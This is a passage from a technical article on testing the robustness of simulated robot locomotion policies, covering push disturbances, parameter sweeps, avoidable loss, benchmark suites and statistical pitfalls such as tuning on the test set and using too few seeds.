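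Chen and colleagues push Hopper, which weighs about 15 kilograms, with 60 newtons for 12 actions in one test and 119 newtons for 10 actions in another. Each action lasts 8 milliseconds, so the pushes change its velocity by about 0.4 and 0.6 metres per second. The force is twice as large in the second test, but the change in velocity is only about 65 per cent larger. When they train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, they change its velocity by 1 metre per second every five seconds. For a robot of 35 kilograms, that is equivalent to a push of 350 newtons for a tenth of a second.

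Two pushes with the same $\Delta v$ can still differ in difficulty. During a half-second push, a Walker2d policy outputs about 62 actions and can brace against the force, but in a tenth of a second it outputs only 12 or 13. A push on the head also turns the body more than a push on the hips, and a robot pushed in mid-air has no foot on the ground to brace with. A report should therefore give the push's duration and the body part pushed as well as $\Delta v$, and the test program should vary when the push occurs in the stride.

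### Sweeping the size, alone and in combination

Finding where a policy begins to fail requires tests at more than one mass. Kim and Sreenath varied Walker2d's mass, inertia, friction and motor strength separately, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the default in steps of 0.1. They marked 0.8 to 1.2 as the range covered in training, so readers can tell interpolation from extrapolation. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead spaces its test masses by equal ratios, from 0.44 to 2.25 times the default, which gives lighter and heavier robots equal emphasis. It tests the middle of that range separately from the two ends.

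Sweeping one parameter at a time can miss failures that occur only when several parameters change together. For example, the leaning robot from earlier, with policy $k = 0.25$ and motor strength $g$, stays up if $kg/m$ is above 0.2.

| Mass $m$ | Motor strength $g$ | $kg/m$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 1 | 0.217 | stays up |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.213 | stays up |
| 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.185 | falls after about 350 steps |

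Testing a full grid soon takes a lot of computation, since three parameters with nine values each give 729 robots. With more than three parameters, testing random combinations of values from their ranges is more practical.

The mean return at each point of a sweep can hide falls. Suppose one policy scores 5,000 in 90 episodes and falls at once in the other ten, scoring 100, while another scores 4,500 every time. Their means are 4,510 and 4,500, but the means of their worst tenths are 100 and 4,500. The mean of the worst tenth is the conditional value at risk that *EPOpt* optimises, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to the expected return. If a researcher pools the episodes of ten policies, the worst tenth may come entirely from one failed training run, so it helps to show each policy separately too.

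### How much of the loss was avoidable?

A drop in return combines what the change would cost any policy with what this policy lost through brittleness. A reference policy $\pi_c$, trained under the changed condition $c$, separates the two:

$$J(\pi) - J_c(\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi) - J_c(\pi_c)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{J_c(\pi_c) - J_c(\pi)}_{\text{avoidable}}$$

In a hypothetical example, two Walker2d policies each score 5,000 on the standard robot by walking at 4 metres per second. Policy A slows to 2 metres per second when the motors are weaker, but it stays up for all 1,000 steps and scores 3,000. Policy B keeps its speed with a heavier torso but falls after 600 steps, so it also scores 3,000.

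| | Policy A, weaker motors | Policy B, heavier torso |
|---|---|---|
| Return before the change | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Return after the change | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Return of the reference after the change | 3,000 | 4,800 |
| Unavoidable loss | 2,000 | 200 |
| Avoidable loss | 0 | 1,800 |

Both policies lost 2,000 points. A different policy could have avoided 1,800 points of that loss for the robot with the heavy torso, but none of it for the robot with weak motors.

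If training fails to find the best policy for the changed robot, the avoidable loss is larger than it appears. Several training runs reduce this risk, and for simple systems an optimal controller removes it. A specialist's success on the heavy robot also doesn't prove that one policy could have handled both the original and heavy robots. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) uses a policy that receives the true physical parameters as its reference on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. A policy without those parameters may be unable to match its return.

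When every policy fails a test, the result is hard to interpret without a reference for comparison. *GEM* (2026) scaled the robot's mass in AntMaze, where the Ant robot has to find its way to a goal. Every method's score fell to nearly zero, including that of a policy that simply copied recorded actions. The paper calls the test uninformative and draws no conclusion about the algorithms. A policy trained at the new masses could have shown whether the task was still possible.

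### What the test suites vary

Several groups have published ready-made collections of disturbances. Some of their experiments disturb the robot only after training, which tests for brittleness. Others also disturb it during training, which measures how hard the disturbed task is to learn.

*RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), varies up to three physical parameters together on MuJoCo robots. For Walker2d, friction ranges from 0.1 to 4 (normally 0.7), torso mass from 0.1 to 5 kilograms and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6 kilograms. The researchers trained five methods with ten seeds each and tested the policies on an evenly spaced grid over these ranges. The table gives the average return over the grid, then the return under the worst condition.

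| Training | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, fixed physics | 2,965 / 114 | 733 / 69 | 2,351 / −546 | 2,600 / −124 |
| Domain randomisation | 4,611 / 1,318 | 1,688 / 245 | 6,170 / 2,211 | 7,501 / 20 |
| M2TD3 | 4,311 / 2,214 | 1,193 / 274 | 4,001 / 2,032 | 5,577 / 2,323 |
| Pinto and colleagues' method | 2,493 / 360 | 276 / 170 | 207 / −212 | 4,651 / 960 |
| Adversary that alters the actions | 1,501 / 16 | 340 / 6 | 1,389 / −819 | 4,198 / −745 |

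(M2TD3 trains against an adversary that picks the physical parameters with the lowest predicted return.)

Domain randomisation has the best average on all four robots, but its Ant score drops from 7,501 on average to 20 in the worst case. The TD3 walker averages 2,965 but falls almost immediately in one condition. Much of that loss was avoidable, because M2TD3's worst result on Walker2d averages 2,214, so it must average at least that much in the conditions where TD3 scores 114. We can't conclude the same for Hopper, where even M2TD3 scores only 274 in the worst case and every policy may fail in the hardest conditions. The suite's normalised scores don't show this difference, because they set M2TD3's result to 1 on every robot.

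Chen and colleagues tested 20 algorithms under 220 conditions, with five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. On a scale where a random policy typically scores 0 and an expert 100, methods designed for robustness led standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the largest. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the four levels change gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. For one robot arm, however, the mildest level cuts motor strength to 40 per cent of normal and the most severe doubles it, so the overall trend only partly reflects the size of the changes.

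The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. SAC with domain randomisation did best under changed physics, as expected, but also under delays. In a combined test on Hopper, a delay of one or two actions (8 or 16 milliseconds) reduced the score by about two-thirds. Changes to the physics reduced it more, and all the disturbances together reduced it more than any single one.

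*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 60 tasks and can disturb observations, actions, rewards or physics, during training, testing or both. In its tests of HalfCheetah policies trained with PPO, returns dropped quickly as noise in the observations or actions grew, especially when training had included no noise. In another experiment, a language model chose the errors in Ant's observations, and these did more damage than uniform noise from the same range.

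To test for brittleness with the Real-World RL suite, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies under ordinary conditions, then changed friction, damping and limb lengths. In many cases the policy failed completely. The suite's most dramatic figures come from a different experiment, in which delays, noise, failing sensors and a changing body were present during training. A deep method called D4PG averaged 983 out of 1,000 on the ordinary walker, 514 with easy versions of all the disturbances at once, and 75 with medium ones. Each easy disturbance on its own had left D4PG close to its best score.

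These suites test changes in starting pose less than changes in physics. *OmniPiano* (2026) does vary starting poses, but for piano-playing robot hands. *MSK-Bench* (2026), which tests simulated bodies driven by muscles, includes a comparison of two methods under the same success criteria and disturbance sizes.

### Does a result on one Hopper hold for another?

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained the same algorithms on the standard Gym Hopper, the same Hopper without early termination, and the DeepMind Control Suite's Hopper, with 30 seeds each. The Control Suite's Hopper has an extra joint in its torso and gets no reward while it lies on the ground.

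SAC learned to hop in Gym but did poorly in the Control Suite. MBPO and ALM, which also learn a model of the dynamics, did as well as SAC or better in Gym but got no reward in the Control Suite. The termination rule explains little of this, since SAC and ALM got similar returns in Gym without it, though MBPO did need it. Moderate tuning did not make either model-based method work in the Control Suite, although TD-MPC2, another model-based method, does well there.

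The rule mattered more for DIAYN, an algorithm that learns behaviours that are easy to tell apart, without a task reward. In Gym, it had produced various ways of hopping. In the Control Suite, where a fall doesn't end the episode, the robot mostly moved into a distinctive pose and stayed there.

Voelcker and colleagues trained each algorithm from scratch on each version of the task, so their results are about how algorithms rank, not how a trained policy performs when its robot changes. Rankings of robust training methods may be just as fragile. Pinto and colleagues' method helped in their own experiments, but in the suite by Zouitine and colleagues it has a lower average score than plain TD3 on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. The two studies use different underlying algorithms and different ranges of physics, and either difference could explain the result. A claim that a method makes policies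 robust therefore needs support from more than one version of the task.

### Errors in tuning, counting and scoring

Researchers often choose an algorithm's settings by its performance on the same test they report. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) found that performance often differed considerably between tuning and testing, and recommended tuning on several seeds and evaluating on others. Disturbances should be separated in the same way. If a researcher picks the best settings on a grid of masses and frictions and then reports returns on that grid, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, those returns partly reflect the search. It would be better to tune at some masses and report results at others.

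Too few seeds are another problem. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of training runs affects the risk of a wrong conclusion. In the Walker2d results above, M2TD3 leads domain randomisation by 896 points in the worst case, but the standard deviations between seeds are 1,330 and 778. With ten seeds each, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the lead runs from about −150 to 1,940, so the lead could be chance. If $d$ is the true difference and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, the number of seeds per method that gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level is roughly

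$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{d^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{1{,}330^2 + 778^2}{896^2} \approx 23$$

Running more test episodes with the same ten policies would not make up for the missing seeds, because the variation is mostly between policies.

Finally, a return can change because the reward itself depends on the robot's mass. Humanoid's reward subtracts a penalty for contact forces, up to a cap, so a heavier Humanoid, which presses harder on the ground, can lose points without walking any worse. The rewards for Hopper and Walker2d have no such term, so a heavier robot that moves the same way with the same commands earns the same reward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend adding up each part of a reward separately, which would expose the effect of the contact penalty. Distance travelled and the share of episodes without a fall don't depend on the reward.
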